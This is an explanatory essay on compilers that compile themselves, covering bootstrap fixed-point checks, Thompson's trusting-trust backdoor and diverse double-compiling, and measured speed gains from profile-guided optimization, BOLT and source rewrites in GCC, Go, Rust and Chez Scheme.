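The argument also fails if the optimizer has a time limit. It assumes that M(S) is the same mapping no matter which machine code computes it, but with a time limit, the output depends on how quickly the compiler runs. For example, an optimizer might search for better code until 60 seconds have passed. Stage 2 runs faster than stage 1, so it gets further in that time and may find code that stage 1 missed. Stage 3 could then be faster than stage 2.

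### OCaml's fixpoint check

OCaml's developers check for what they call a fixed point. The source code includes a seed compiler, stored in a folder called `boot` as bytecode, a compact internal code that an interpreter executes. OCaml's *Bootstrapping the compiler* explains when developers have to replace the seed, for example after they change the format of bytecode instructions or the way the compiler's files represent types.

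They first use the stored compiler to translate the edited source, which gives them stage 1. Then they run a command called `make bootstrap`. The instructions in OCaml's *Makefile* amount to this:

1. Copy stage 1 into `boot` and use it to compile the source, which gives stage 2.
2. Copy stage 2 into `boot` and use it to compile the source, which gives stage 3.
3. Remove the debugging information and compare stage 2 with stage 3.

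If the bytecode format has changed, stage 1 is a cross-compiler. It runs on the old interpreter and emits code for the new one, much as NELIAC on the M-460 emitted code for the 1604. By stage 2, both the compiler and its output use the new format.

When the files match, the program prints "Fixpoint reached, bootstrap succeeded." When they don't, it reports that the build has not reached the fixpoint and suggests one more cycle. This response is milder than GCC's. Older installation instructions for OCaml likewise say that a mismatch "does not necessarily mean something went wrong". They recommend a second attempt, which will either crash almost at once or reach the fixpoint.

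A second attempt can work because traces of the seed sometimes take an extra round to disappear. Suppose every compiler stamps its own builder's version number on its output, and a version 9 seed builds stage 1 from version 10 source. Stage 1 stamps a 9 on stage 2. A version 10 compiler built stage 2, so stage 2 stamps a 10 on stage 3, and stage 3 does the same to stage 4. Stages 3 and 4 therefore match, while stages 2 and 3 differ even though every compiler worked correctly. The derivation fails for stage 2 because S, with this stamping rule in it, describes a slightly different mapping depending on which compiler translates it.

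The ready-made compiler used to start the build ordinarily leaves no trace in the result. Lepiller (2021) contributed patches to Guix, a system for building software from source, that replaced OCaml's ready-made compiler with one from a separate project called camlboot. The replacement took around four hours to build. Guix then used it to compile the standard source of OCaml 4.07.1, and the resulting files were identical to those produced with the ready-made compiler, apart from the names of the directories in which Guix stores its output.

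## Why a compiler that reproduces itself may still be wrong or far from optimal

When stages 2 and 3 match, this shows only that the compiler produces a copy of itself when given its own source code. A program that ignored its input and always printed a copy of itself would also pass this test without compiling anything.

When a compiler reproduces itself but is still wrong, the cause is usually a mistake in S. Suppose S never uses multiplication, and its rule for translating multiplication emits an addition by mistake. Every stage applies the bad rule to users' programs, but no stage applies it when compiling S, so stages 2 and 3 match. As Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the comparison tests only the features that the compiler's own source uses. Even a proof that S is correct doesn't guarantee that the compiler is correct.

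### A wrong compiler built from correct source

In *Will Informatics Be Able to Justify the Construction of Large Computer Based Systems?*, Goerigk and Langmaack (2003) divide a full proof that a compiler works into three parts: proving that the translation rules preserve meaning, that S carries out those rules, and that the executable does what S specifies. They found plenty of research on the rules and on S, but almost none on the executable. Goerigk (2000) noted in *Proving Preservation of Partial Correctness with ACL2* that, for the executable, people relied in practice on the "strong compiler bootstrap test", which compares stages 2 and 3. Niklaus Wirth, the designer of Pascal, had proposed this test.

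Goerigk's theorem about this test confirms that a mismatch means something is wrong, but a compiler can pass the test and still be incorrect. *Compiler Verification Revisited* (Goerigk, 2000) proves this with a counterexample in ACL2, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The counterexample is a compiler for a small Lisp-like language whose source is correct. Its executable reproduces itself exactly from that source, yet translates some other programs wrongly.

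Such an executable can mistranslate as few as two programs, one of which must be S. If the executable, W, translated S correctly, its output would be a correct compiler. But W passes the test, so that output is W itself, and W would be correct. A wrong compiler that passes must therefore mistranslate S into a copy of itself.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch this, because a test suite would have to include one of the two programs out of an unlimited number. S is easy to include, but the tester would also need to know the correct machine code for S beforehand. Goerigk and Langmaack doubted that anyone had ever checked a compiler's executable that way. They recommended inspecting the machine code of one initial compiler against its source, piece by piece, and then using that compiler to build others. Wheeler objects that the inspection would take far too much labour for an industrial compiler,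 whose optimizations make the machine code hard to match with the source.

The derivation of the fixed point assumed that the seed translates S correctly. Goerigk's result means that reaching a fixed point can't confirm this.

### A compiler that compiled itself inside a proof

The developers of CakeML, a compiler for a functional language related to OCaml, avoided the need for a trustworthy seed. They defined their compiler as a mathematical function inside HOL4, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved that the function preserves meaning for every program it compiles. Then, according to CakeML's project page, they had the compiler compile itself inside the prover. HOL4 worked out the result by logical inference, so the result was a theorem too. In outline:

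```
for every program P:    M(S)(P) does what P specifies
by calculation:         M(S)(S)  =  B
therefore:              B does what S specifies
```

B is a particular string of machine code, and the last line follows from replacing P with S. The earlier derivation used the same substitution but relied on the assumption that the first compiler ran correctly. That assumption is unnecessary here because no earlier compiler translates S.

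The compiler existed as a function in the prover's logic, but a compiler's input is normally program text. CakeML therefore has two front ends, one that turns functions in the logic into CakeML programs and one that reads ordinary text. The developers used the first to compile a version of the compiler that contained the second, producing an executable that programmers could use in the normal way.

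The proof still depends on the prover, the definition of what CakeML programs mean, and the mathematical description of the processor. People have found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. But a prover bug undermines the proof only if it lets a false theorem through unnoticed, which is much less likely than an ordinary compiler bug. *Bootstrapping a verified compiler for an imperative language in Rocq* (Korban, 2025) takes a similar approach for a small language with loops and arrays, partly to avoid "extraction", in which a tool converts the proved compiler into a language such as OCaml and an ordinary compiler then translates it.

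A correctness proof doesn't make a compiler fast. *Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* sets "acceptable performance" as its goal, and Wheeler notes that a compiler proved correct may leave out useful optimizations because they are hard to prove safe.

### One source, several fixed points

Programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, which computers store as the number 10. A compiler has to replace `\n` with 10, but the Rust compiler's source never mentions the number. Its rule is, in effect, that where a program contains `\n`, the compiler should insert the character `\n`. The compiler that translates this rule supplies the 10, and the new compiler then supplies it to the next one. *Whence '\n'?* traces the value back through Rust's history to the early compiler written in OCaml, and from there to OCaml's own source, which contains the number.

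If someone had altered one Rust executable to use 11, it would have built a compiler that also used 11 from the same source, and so would every later compiler. The source is compatible with both the altered and unaltered compilers, and each reproduces itself. The version stamp described earlier was also a trace of the seed, but it disappeared after one extra round, whereas the 11 would persist indefinitely.

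Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that such a trace can be harmful. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a C compiler whose executable gave him secret access to Unix systems by altering the login program as it compiled it. The compiler's source contained no sign of this backdoor, and recompiling from that source did not remove it. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried the compiler on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed, and later gave assurances that it had not left the company. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had warned of the same possibility in a 1974 study of the security of the Multics operating system.

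Goerigk's counterexample is a formal version of Thompson's. It has a correct and an incorrect executable for the same source, and each reproduces itself when it compiles that source. A user therefore can't tell which one they have by reading the source or repeating the compilation.

### Checking with a second compiler

Another compiler can reveal it. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail and named it *diverse double-compiling*. Let A be the executable under suspicion, S its source, and T a compiler of separate origin that can compile S. The tester uses T as the seed:

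```
stage 1  =  run(T, S)
stage 2  =  run(stage 1, S)
compare stage 2 with A
```

If T translates S correctly and the compiler is deterministic, stage 2 is M(S)(S). If A's suppliers built it from S in the usual stages, with nothing added, then A is M(S)(S) too, and the two files match byte for byte. A hidden property in A would show up as a difference, unless T happened to introduce the same one. (If the suppliers built A with a compiler made from some other source, such as an older version, the tester compiles that source with T first and then uses the result to compile S.)

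This differs from GCC's comparison only in that stage 2 and A come from different seed compilers. GCC's stages 2 and 3 come from the same seed, so they can share whatever it passed on.

Wheeler has repeatedly had to explain that the method doesn't need two compilers to emit the same machine code, which they almost never do. T's machine code goes only into stage 1, so T can be as crude as any other seed and can even run on another kind of processor. T could also be malicious, provided its tampering doesn't affect this job. Because the tester chooses T, perhaps long after the attack, an attacker would have had to corrupt every compiler the tester might pick.

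Wheeler tried the method on Goerigk's two executables, using an existing Lisp system as T. The result matched the correct executable but not the incorrect one. The lines that differed referred to the login program, which a legitimate compiler would not need to treat specially.

When Wheeler tested tcc, a small C compiler, the self-compiled version reproduced itself but unexpectedly did not match the version he built by starting from GCC. On x86 processors, an instruction can store a number between -128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. tcc mistranslated the check in its own source for numbers that were small enough. A tcc built by GCC performed the check correctly and emitted a certain subtraction in three bytes, while a tcc built by tcc failed to recognise some small numbers and used six. The cause was a bug, not tampering, and the version that reproduced itself generated slightly worse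 code because of it. The files matched after Wheeler rewrote the check and fixed a second fault, in which tcc copied unfilled memory into its output.

Wheeler also wanted to check the GCC executable that came with Fedora Linux, but Fedora had not kept enough information about how it was built, so he built a new GCC executable and successfully applied the method to that. Skrimstad later set up the procedure for the Go compiler, first with two independent starting compilers and then with three. Lepiller's OCaml result is similar evidence, because the files stayed the same when Guix replaced OCaml's ready-made compiler with one from another project.

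A match shows that the executable corresponds to S, but somebody still has to read S because it may contain mistakes or unwelcome features. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2015 edition of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly made the programs it compiled include calls that collected usage data. The method typically wouldn't detect something like that.

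### No compiler always finds the best program

Even if S is correct and the executable translates it faithfully, the executable may be much slower or larger than it needs to be. No compiler can always find the smallest program that does what its input does.

No compiler can always produce the smallest program equivalent to its input, because such a compiler could be used to find out whether any program eventually stops. Suppose a program P takes no input and prints nothing. If P eventually stops, the smallest equivalent program is one that stops immediately. If P runs forever, the smallest equivalent is a tiny endless loop, such as a single instruction that jumps to itself. (Several loops may tie for smallest, but there are only a few to list.) Compiling P and looking at the output would therefore show whether P ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this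 for every P.

The argument also applies to speed. The fastest equivalent of a silent program that stops is one that stops immediately, so a compiler that always found the fastest equivalent would reveal whether any silent program stops.

Every correct compiler has a better one. For any correct compiler C, there is a program N that produces no output and runs forever, but that C does not reduce to the smallest infinite loop. Otherwise, C could be used to solve the halting problem. Adding a rule to C that outputs the smallest loop when the input is exactly N gives a compiler that does better on N and as well on every other program. The same argument applies to the new compiler, so there is no best compiler. Computer scientists call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers.

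The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees only that a compiler can be improved by adding a special case for one useless program, and it gives no general way to find N. The theorem would still hold for a compiler that was nearly perfect on every program people write. Turing's result rules out a single method for finding the smallest version of every program, but it doesn't prevent someone from finding the smallest version of a particular program, such as the compiler itself.

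The better evidence that real compilers fall short is the optimizations they miss. In one of Godbolt's examples, GCC recalculated the length of a string for every character in it, which a programmer could avoid by moving one line. If a compiler's own source contains such a loop and its optimizer cannot prove the repeated calculation unnecessary, every stage will repeat it.

Compiling itself can make a compiler only as fast as its optimizer's rules can make its current source code, which may be much slower than the fastest possible compiler. To make it faster than that, somebody has to change the source code.

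## How large the one-time gain has been

In the memo that Olsen quotes, Hart and Levin estimated that compiled Lisp functions ran roughly 40 times as fast as they had in the interpreter. Their compiler was written in Lisp, so it probably gained about as much by compiling itself, although the estimate was not a timing of the compiler. A function that spent most of its time in routines that were already machine code would have gained less. Hart and Levin also wrote that a compiled function usually took 70 to 80 percent of the storage of its original definition.

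Olsen attributes the large speedup to the interpreter, which was not especially efficient. The one-time gain can be large when the compiler previously ran in a slow interpreter, but is very small when a good optimizing compiler had already compiled it.

### Building a new GCC with the previous one

GCC's installation guide recommends the three-stage build mainly as a test, but adds that the resulting compiler "could also have better performance". *How big (and fast) is going to be GCC 8?* (Liška, 2018) compared several builds of GCC 8 shortly before its release. Liška built one directly with GCC 7.3.0, so it was an optimized stage 1 compiler. Another went through the full bootstrap, so GCC 8 had generated its machine code. He timed both on the same Intel machine, mostly on large source files.

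The two compilers were almost equally fast. In the timings he posted on Sourceware, which hosts GCC's mailing lists, the one built by GCC 7.3.0 took on average 115.17 percent as long as his reference compiler, and the self-compiled one, built by GCC 8, took 115.15 percent. They compiled tramp3d, a C++ test program, in 28.28 and 28.17 seconds respectively. On another large file, the self-compiled one was a tenth of a second slower.

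GCC 8 generated different machine code for itself than GCC 7.3.0 did, but the result was no faster. In Liška's fuller tables on Sourceware, the C++ compiler's code is 13.76 megabytes when built by GCC 7.3.0 and 13.91 megabytes, about 1 percent larger, when built by GCC 8. The two ways of building GCC 7 also gave compile times within about 2 percent of each other on the large files.

Both builds of GCC 8 look slow partly because the reference compiler, a packaged copy of GCC 7.3.0, was built with profile-guided optimization (explained below). GCC 8 also does more work. When GCC 7.3.0 built both versions with the same settings, GCC 8 took about 7 percent longer than GCC 7 to compile the same files. The same compiler generated the machine code for both, so the difference came from their source code, and compiling GCC 8 with itself recovered none of the lost time.

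Results for Clang are similar. *PGO for cross compilation* reports an experiment in which GCC 13 and Clang 18 each built Clang 20.1.6, and the two copies then compiled the database program SQLite. The copy built by GCC took 20.5 seconds and the one built by Clang took 20.2. When the older GCC 11 and Clang 14 were the builders, the copy built by GCC was faster, at 19.7 seconds against 20.0. None of these copies had compiled itself, but the choice between good optimizing compilers made very little difference.

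The gain can also be in memory. The Rust compiler, rustc, uses LLVM to generate machine code, and its developers compile that copy of LLVM with another LLVM. *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code* (Kobzol, 2022) describes updating the LLVM that does the compiling from version 13.0.0 to 14.0.2. Rustc hardly became faster, but its peak memory use fell by 4.75 percent on average and by 12.34 percent in the best case. Decades of compiler research have improved code quality much more than this, but it usually changes little from one release to the next.

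### A threefold gain caused by a build setting

In 2017, Oleg Smolsky asked on a GCC mailing list why GCC 5.4 was three times as fast on large files when he built it with the full bootstrap. The compiler he started from, GCC 4.8, was only a few versions older, so a threefold gain from self-compilation would have been very surprising.

Markus (2017), in *gcc performance and bootstrap*, found the cause in Smolsky's build command. Smolsky had supplied his own compiler options, which only named a folder to search. They replaced GCC's defaults, including the option that turns on optimization. In the build without the bootstrap, those options applied to the finished compiler, so GCC 4.8 compiled it without optimization. The later stages of the bootstrap build used their own options, which included optimization. Markus advised adding the missing option and comparing again.

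The comparison shows roughly how much an optimizer speeds up GCC. A team whose seed compiler did not optimize at all might see a gain of about that size at stage 2. The comparison does not measure the benefit of compiling GCC with itself rather than with GCC 4.8.

GCC's normal build goes through the same change, because stage 1 is usually unoptimized. Toolybird (2021), in *[gcc] speed up the build (a lot!)*, turned on optimization for stage 1 on an Arch Linux desktop computer. The whole build then took 32 minutes instead of 40, even though optimizing stage 1 takes extra time. As expected from the fixed-point derivation, the final binaries were identical, apart from GCC's Go compiler, which already had a separate reproducibility problem.

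Internal self-checks can distort comparisons too. A user reported to GCC Bugzilla that a development version of GCC 7 was slow, then found that it performed like version 6.2.1 once he set the checks to the level used in releases. Some of the checks take time that grows with the square of the input size. Options that change the code a compiler emits by default can also alter how long it takes to compile, so File Descriptor Two's *Building a Host-Tuned GCC to Make GCC Compile Faster* left those defaults alone when comparing two copies of GCC 16 and changed only how the compiler itself was built.

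### Go's compiler became slower

Through version 1.4, the standard compiler for the Go language was a C program. For version 1.5, released in August 2015, its developers converted it to Go with a purpose-built tool. Go's release notes call the result "in effect the same program in a different language". The compiler could now compile itself, but builds took about twice as long as before.

After Go's compiler was automatically translated into Go, it compiled programs at half its previous speed, though Go's benchmark programs ran a few percent faster on average than under version 1.4. According to the release notes, the compiler slowed down because the translation produced Go code that no experienced Go programmer would write and that performed poorly. Moving a compiler into its own language changes both its source code and the compiler used to compile it, and either change can make it slower.

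The developers then had to recover the lost speed by hand. In *Go 1.7 toolchain improvements*, Cheney timed full builds of three projects on a ThinkPad laptop. The largest, with 512 packages, still took about 2.2 times as long as under Go 1.4.3. The developers had translated the linker, which joins compiled pieces into a finished program, from C in the same way. After further work on its source, it was about 10 percent faster than the C version on any sizeable program and up to 30 percent faster on very large ones.

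For Go 1.8, Robert Griesemer and Matthew Dempsky rewrote the parser, the part of the compiler that works out the structure of the source text. The new parser was no slower than the old one, even though it had to convert its output to the old format for the rest of the compiler. In *Go 1.8 toolchain improvements*, Cheney (2016) expected compile times to improve by 15 percent on average over Go 1.7. An improvement of that size would cut the largest project's compile time from 2.2 times the Go 1.4.3 level to nearly 1.9 times.

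Go 1.8 also shows how much a self-hosting compiler can gain from a new optimizer. Version 1.7 introduced a new back-end for Intel machines, and version 1.8 extended it to the other processors. On 64-bit ARM, a benchmark that parses Go source code took 25 percent less time when compiled with Go 1.8 than with 1.7. On Intel, where both versions had the new back-end, the same benchmark showed no clear change. Cheney did not time the compiler itself on ARM, but it is also a Go program, so the new back-end probably made its code faster by a similar amount. Any extra work the back-end had to do would have offset some of that gain.

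### Measuring the compiler while it runs

An ordinary optimizer has to guess which parts of a program will run most. A compiler's source is full of tests for mistakes in the user's program, for example, and the code that handles a mistake rarely runs. Profile-guided optimization replaces some of those guesses with measurements. Woerister (2020), in *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler*, describes three steps:

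1. Build a version of the compiler with added counters.
2. Use it to compile a set of typical programs, and save the counts as a profile.
3. Build the compiler again from the same source, and give the optimizer the profile.

The optimizer can then move rarely used code away from frequently used code, copy small functions into the places that call them most, and keep the values used most often in the processor's registers. These changes don't alter the compiler's behavior, so the new compiler still emits the same code for users' programs.

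The profile is new information. The source, S, specifies what the compiler does with every possible program, but not which programs people will give it. If D is the profile, the stages become:

```
stage 2  =  run(stage 1, (S, D))  =  M(S)(S, D)
stage 3  =  run(stage 2, (S, D))  =  M(S)(S, D)
```

Stages 2 and 3 still match if both use the same profile, but the fixed point now depends on both S and D, so a different profile can produce different machine code from the same source.

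Fast and slow executables of the same compiler take the same branches when they compile the same programs, so a profile that only counts how often each part of the source runs is the same for both. Profiling the faster compiler and rebuilding it therefore adds nothing new unless the training programs change.

Experiments with Clang support this. Clang can place its counters according to the structure of the source or add them later, to its own internal version of the program. *PGO for cross compilation* describes collecting profiles on Linux and using them to build Clang for Windows. Source-level profiles made Clang 25 percent faster this way, compared with 30 percent when the profile and the final build were both for Linux. Profiles from counters in the internal version gave 36 percent on Linux but only 15 percent when the Linux profile was used for Windows. Source-level profiles still gave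 a 27 percent gain when Clang 14 built the version with counters and Clang 20 built the final one.

In practice, profiles vary from one build to the next. Rust's build system stores the results of ordinary compilations of LLVM and reuses them when nothing has changed. Kobzol (2023) explains in *How to improve Rust compiler's CI in 2023* that this does not work well for the profile-guided build. The system collects a new profile each time and the profiles differ, so the optimizer's input changes even if LLVM's source does not.

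### How much profiles have gained

Profile-guided optimization has sped up recent compilers much more than self-compilation alone. The table compares each profile-guided build with an ordinary optimized build of the same compiler. Some builds also used link-time optimization.

| Compiler | What it compiled | Time saved with a profile | Time saved with a profile and link-time optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
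| GCC 4.8 | Firefox | 11% | 11% |
| GCC 8 | Nine source files | 9% | 12% |
| rustc, 2020 | Several Rust projects | 10–16% | Not measured |
| Clang 20 | SQLite | 22–26% | 28–32% |

The GCC 4.8 result comes from Trippelsdorf (2013), *Compiler speed (vanilla vs. LTO, PGO and LTO+PGO)*, and measures processor time. Using the profile saved about as much time when the compiler built the Linux kernel. Link-time optimization alone saved about 2 percent on Firefox and nothing measurable on the kernel. The GCC 8 figures come from Liška's tables. The Clang figures come from the experiment with SQLite, a single program, so the choice of test may explain part of the gap between Clang and the others.

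Woerister found that building rustc with a profile reduced elapsed time by 10 to 16 percent, and the savings held up when he repeated each benchmark 20 times to reduce random variation. He had almost concluded that profiles were not worth the trouble for Rust, because rustc executed only about 5 percent fewer instructions and the build took nearly three times as long. He suggested that time fell more than the instruction count because the profile had improved the use of the instruction cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used code, so that instructions reached the processor sooner. All his measurements came from one machine, and he warned that another processor might give different results.

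Rustc also has two large parts, LLVM, which is written in C++, and the rest, which is written in Rust. A gain in one part helps only while that part is running. One of Woerister's test projects spent more than 80 percent of its compilation in LLVM, so cutting the work of the Rust part by 5 percent saved only about 1 percent of the total.

Compilers seem to be good candidates for profile-guided optimization. Pal and Kulkarni (2026), in *Empirical Observations About Profile-Guided Optimizations for Mainstream C/C++ Compilers*, tested it on 27 small programs for embedded systems, with 20 inputs each. Even with the best combination of profile and input for each program, the average gain was 8 percent with GCC and 4 percent with Clang. A badly matched profile could make a program much slower. Even a profile from the same input used in the test was not always the best one.

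### Rearranging the finished compiler

BOLT, which began as a research project at Facebook, applies profiles to a finished executable. It measures the program as it runs, then rearranges the machine code without recompiling the source. It places code that often runs together in nearby memory, which makes better use of the instruction cache. BOLT can improve a program even after profile-guided and link-time optimization.

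*BOLT'ed Clang* (Yakubova and Meijer, 2025), presented at the EuroLLVM conference, reports that an optimized build of Clang 20 on ARM processors was 27 percent faster than a standard build when compiling LLVM. They describe the faster build as optimized with link-time optimization and profiles as well as BOLT, so BOLT may not account for the whole gain.

An earlier Clang treated the same way had taken 4 percent longer than the standard build to compile SQLite. Yakubova and Meijer suspected that the training was the cause, because BOLT had measured Clang compiling LLVM, which is written in modern C++, while SQLite is written in C. Adding a set of mostly C programs to the training improved Clang 19 by a further 6 percent. Clang 20 was already 20 percent faster on SQLite without those programs, and adding them gained less than 2 percent more. More measurements helped when the training had missed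 an important kind of program, but made little difference once it covered the main kinds.

### Rust's build changes in 2022

Kobzol and other Rust developers spent much of 2022 improving how they built rustc, mostly without changing its source code. The table lists the successful changes on Linux for which Kobzol gives average savings. Cycles are ticks of the processor's clock and, unlike instruction counts, reflect delays.

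| Change to the build | What fell | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile LLVM on popular packages instead of one core library | Instructions | 2.48% | 5.56% |
| Compile LLVM with LLVM 14 instead of 13 | Peak memory | 4.75% | 12.34% |
| Update the packages used for profiling | Instructions | 0.75% | 2.71% |
| Give each rustc process its own profile file | Instructions | 0.34% | 1.23% |
| Add packages that use neglected language features | Instructions | 0.51% | 1.29% |
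| Give each process its own file for LLVM's profile | Instructions | 0.63% | 1.03% |
| Switch linkers and merge identical functions | Cycles | 3.06% | 6.11% |
| Apply BOLT to LLVM | Cycles | 3.67% | 6.60% |
| Apply BOLT to LLVM | Peak memory | 3.97% | 10.25% |
| Optimize across all of rustc's packages at link time | Instructions | 4.10% | 9.62% |

Several copies of rustc had been running at once and accidentally overwriting each other's measurements, which left the optimizer with incomplete counts. The separate profile files fixed this. The gain from switching linkers was partly a surprise. Kobzol had hoped that merging identical functions would shrink the compiler's main file. The file hardly shrank, but the compiler became faster, and he later found that most of the improvement came from the new linker itself.

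Combined, the six average savings in instructions would come to about 8.5 percent, but this total is rough because the developers changed their benchmarks during the year. They also tested the compiler on some of the same programs they used to train it, which Kobzol called "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy". The gains on other people's programs may therefore be smaller, although adding packages to the training also seemed to help with packages outside it.

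Several other ideas failed or proved impractical. A more detailed kind of profiling gave mixed results and needed another rebuild. The most thorough form of link-time optimization took much longer without a clear benefit over the lighter form. The macOS builds could not use profiles because the build machines were too slow. In 2023, Kobzol reported that letting rustc use newer processor instructions would save about 2 percent of cycles, but rustc would stop running on some older computers.

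In February 2023, an optimized Linux build of rustc took two and a half hours and compiled LLVM four times. Better ordering later removed some of the repeated work. The optimized build was still worthwhile because the compiler has so many users. Zaitsev's *Accessible Software Performance* lists gains of up to 15 percent in rustc's compilation speed from using profiles, and notes that the Rust project now uses profiles, link-time optimization and post-link tools such as BOLT by default.

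Kobzol liked these techniques because they keep working as the compiler changes. Rewriting a function may undo an earlier speedup made by hand, but the build system applies its optimizations to every new version. Each technique can be switched on only once, however, and Kobzol conceded that "there's just not that many of them".

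## Why further gains need new source code

Profiles, link-time optimization and tools such as BOLT change how builders produce a compiler but leave its source, S, unchanged. Once builders have used all of them, the compiler reaches a fixed point again, and only changes to S can make it faster. A person usually makes these changes, though lately an AI system may.

Call the present source S1 and the edited source S2. The old compiler is the seed for the new one:

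```
fixed point 1  =  M(S1)(S1)
stage 1        =  run(fixed point 1, S2)  =  M(S1)(S2)
fixed point 2  =  run(stage 1, S2)        =  M(S2)(S2)
```

Two compilations lead from one fixed point to the next, and the compiler stays there until someone writes S3.

*The Development of Chez Scheme* (Dybvig, 2006) describes two decades of such steps. Chez Scheme is an implementation of Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and Dybvig wrote its compiler in Scheme.

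| Version | Released | Change to the source | Effect on the compiler's own speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1987 | Better code for loops, recursive definitions and simple built-in operations | Faster, despite the extra work |
| 3 | 1989 | The reader, which takes in source text, moved from C to Scheme | The reader became faster |
| 4 | 1991 | New data formats, and procedure arguments kept in registers | 30% faster |
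| 5 | 1994 | Cheaper calls to local procedures | About 25% faster |

The gains in versions 4 and 5 multiply to a factor of about 1.6, none of which would have come from recompiling version 3. Some of the gain in version 4 did not depend on better machine code, because Dybvig and his student Bob Hieb had also replaced the compiler's internal linked lists with compact records that it could read faster.

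Dybvig's team expected the Scheme version of the reader to be a little slower than the C version, but it was faster, partly because they found Scheme code easier to tune. Being in Scheme, the reader also benefited from later improvements to the compiler, and it sped up again in version 4.

### Optimizations that repay their cost

People used Chez Scheme interactively, so a slow compiler would have annoyed them all day. While working on version 2, the team made it a rule to discard any optimization that did not speed up the compiler enough to make up for the time spent performing it.

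Niklaus Wirth applied the same test to his Modula-2 and Oberon compilers. Franz, one of Wirth's doctoral students, recalls in his memoir *Oberon – The Overlooked Jewel* that Wirth judged a compiler by how quickly it compiled itself. Franz did not know where the idea came from but thought it might be Wirth's own. Vicky Markstein also proposed the rule at IBM's Yorktown laboratory, according to a message by the compiler researcher Preston Briggs that Langdale (1995) quoted in an online discussion.

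The condition follows from the earlier formula for a compiler's final speed. If a new optimization multiplies the compiler's work by (1 + c) and the speed of its machine code by r, a self-compilation that took T seconds changes as follows:

```
time before  =  T
time after   =  T × (1 + c) / r

keep the optimization if  r > 1 + c
```

If the new source code gives the compiler 10 percent more work, as in the earlier example, the speedup must exceed 1.1 for the compiler to run faster overall, so 1.3 is enough but 1.05 is not. Developers have to time stage 2 to see the result, because the old compiler generated stage 1's machine code.

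The value of c includes both the time the compiler spends performing the optimization on every program and the time it spends compiling the source code added for the optimization. If the optimization slows every compilation by 10 percent and makes S take 2 percent longer to compile, then 1 + c is 1.10 × 1.02, or 1.122. An optimization with r = 1.11 would then fail the test even though users' programs compiled slightly faster. Developers can avoid this distortion by timing both compilers on the old source.

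An optimization can also reduce the compiler's total work. Paul W. (2024) pointed out in a reply to McIlroy that removing code early leaves less for the later phases to process.

Some developers applied the test to size. Hague (2012), in *A Forgotten Principle of Compiler Design*, quotes a passage in which Franz names two measures, the time a compiler takes to compile itself and the size of the resulting program. Every new feature had to improve at least one of them. Langdale had heard that the developers of the first C compiler added a language feature only if the compiler, rebuilt with the feature, was no larger. That is hearsay, but it fits McIlroy's recollection that when Dennis Ritchie added an optimization to his self-compiling compiler, the source grew but the compiled program might shrink.

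### What the rule threw out

Few developers have published both r and c for a compiler compiling itself. *Benchmark Results for cs.module*, an undated page about the compiler for the Sather language, gives enough figures to calculate them. The Sather developers built their compiler with all 32 combinations of five optimizations, then timed each copy compiling the compiler's source with optimizations off. They also recorded how long each copy had taken to build. The ranges below come from switching on one optimization while keeping the other four fixed.

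| Optimization | Speed of the compiler's code (r) | Work of compiling (1 + c) |
|---|---|---|
| Inlining | 1.18–1.21 | 1.32–1.57 |
| Moving unchanging calculations out of loops | 0.99–1.01 | 1.25–1.54 |
| Computing repeated expressions once | 0.99–1.01 | 0.99–1.01 |

Inlining, which replaces a call to a procedure with a copy of the procedure's body, was the only one of the three that clearly made the compiler faster. It still fails the rule, because self-compilation would have taken about 10 percent longer even in the most favourable combination. It also fails on size, because it made the executable about 4 percent larger. Moving calculations out of loops, as in the currency example, added at least a quarter to the compile time and brought no measurable gain.

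Chez Scheme's rule eliminated several optimizations, including an early source optimizer, which rewrote programs before the rest of the compiler processed them. The code it produced was not fast enough to make up for the time the extra passes took. In early 1996, Dybvig saw an advance copy of a paper by Suresh Jagannathan and Andrew Wright, who had put an inliner in front of Chez Scheme and reported large speedups on substantial programs. Their analysis took far too long for an interactive compiler. Mike Ashley, one of Dybvig's students, adapted a faster one, but it was still too slow.

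Dybvig and another student, Oscar Waddell, then spent months writing an inliner whose running time grew only in proportion to the size of the program. It did at least as well as the slower inliners on every benchmark and clearly better on a few, and it went into version 6.

A failed test need not be final, because a better algorithm can lower c, as Waddell and Dybvig's did, and other changes to the compiler can raise r. Part of Jagannathan and Wright's gain came from turning global calls into local ones. Version 5 had made local calls much faster, a change that came after the early source optimizer.

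Wirth also used the rule to remove things. His Oberon compiler kept a program's names in a sorted tree so that it could look them up quickly. He later decided that a typical procedure had too few names to justify the tree, and he replaced it with a plain list. Franz remembers that the doctoral students were horrified, because the tree was elegant and worked well, but the new compiler was smaller and faster. In *Compiler Construction*, a paper on Wirth's methods, Mössenböck mentions measurements showing that procedures usually have no more than ten names.

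No optimizer in the compiler could have made that change. It would have needed a rule for replacing one data structure with another and information about how many names programmers tend to use. Wirth had that information and used it when he changed S.

### Where the rule misleads

A compiler is an unusual test program because it does little arithmetic on fractions. Hague notes that an optimization for floating-point numbers, which computers usually use to store fractions, might not make the Oberon compiler any faster or smaller. Suppose such an optimization adds 5 percent to the work of compiling and doubles the speed of weather simulations. For the compiler itself, r is about 1, so the optimization fails the rule.

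The rule also counts a second of compiling and a second of running equally, which makes little sense for a program that runs for months on thousands of computers.

According to Franz, the Oberon compilers, which followed Wirth's approach, compiled programs several orders of magnitude faster than the computer manufacturers' own compilers, and on several machines they also produced better code. On newer processors their code fell behind, mainly because rival compilers used graph colouring, a more thorough way to decide which values to keep in registers. Dybvig and Hieb had considered graph colouring for Chez Scheme and rejected it, partly because it might slow compilation.

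Self-compilation time penalizes a large compiler twice, because the compiler has more source code to compile and does more work on each line. Ertl (2018) recalled a 1992 lecture in which Wirth said that the Oberon compiler compiled itself in about 6 seconds and a C++ compiler in about 20 minutes. Some of that 200-fold difference reflects the C++ compiler's size rather than its speed.

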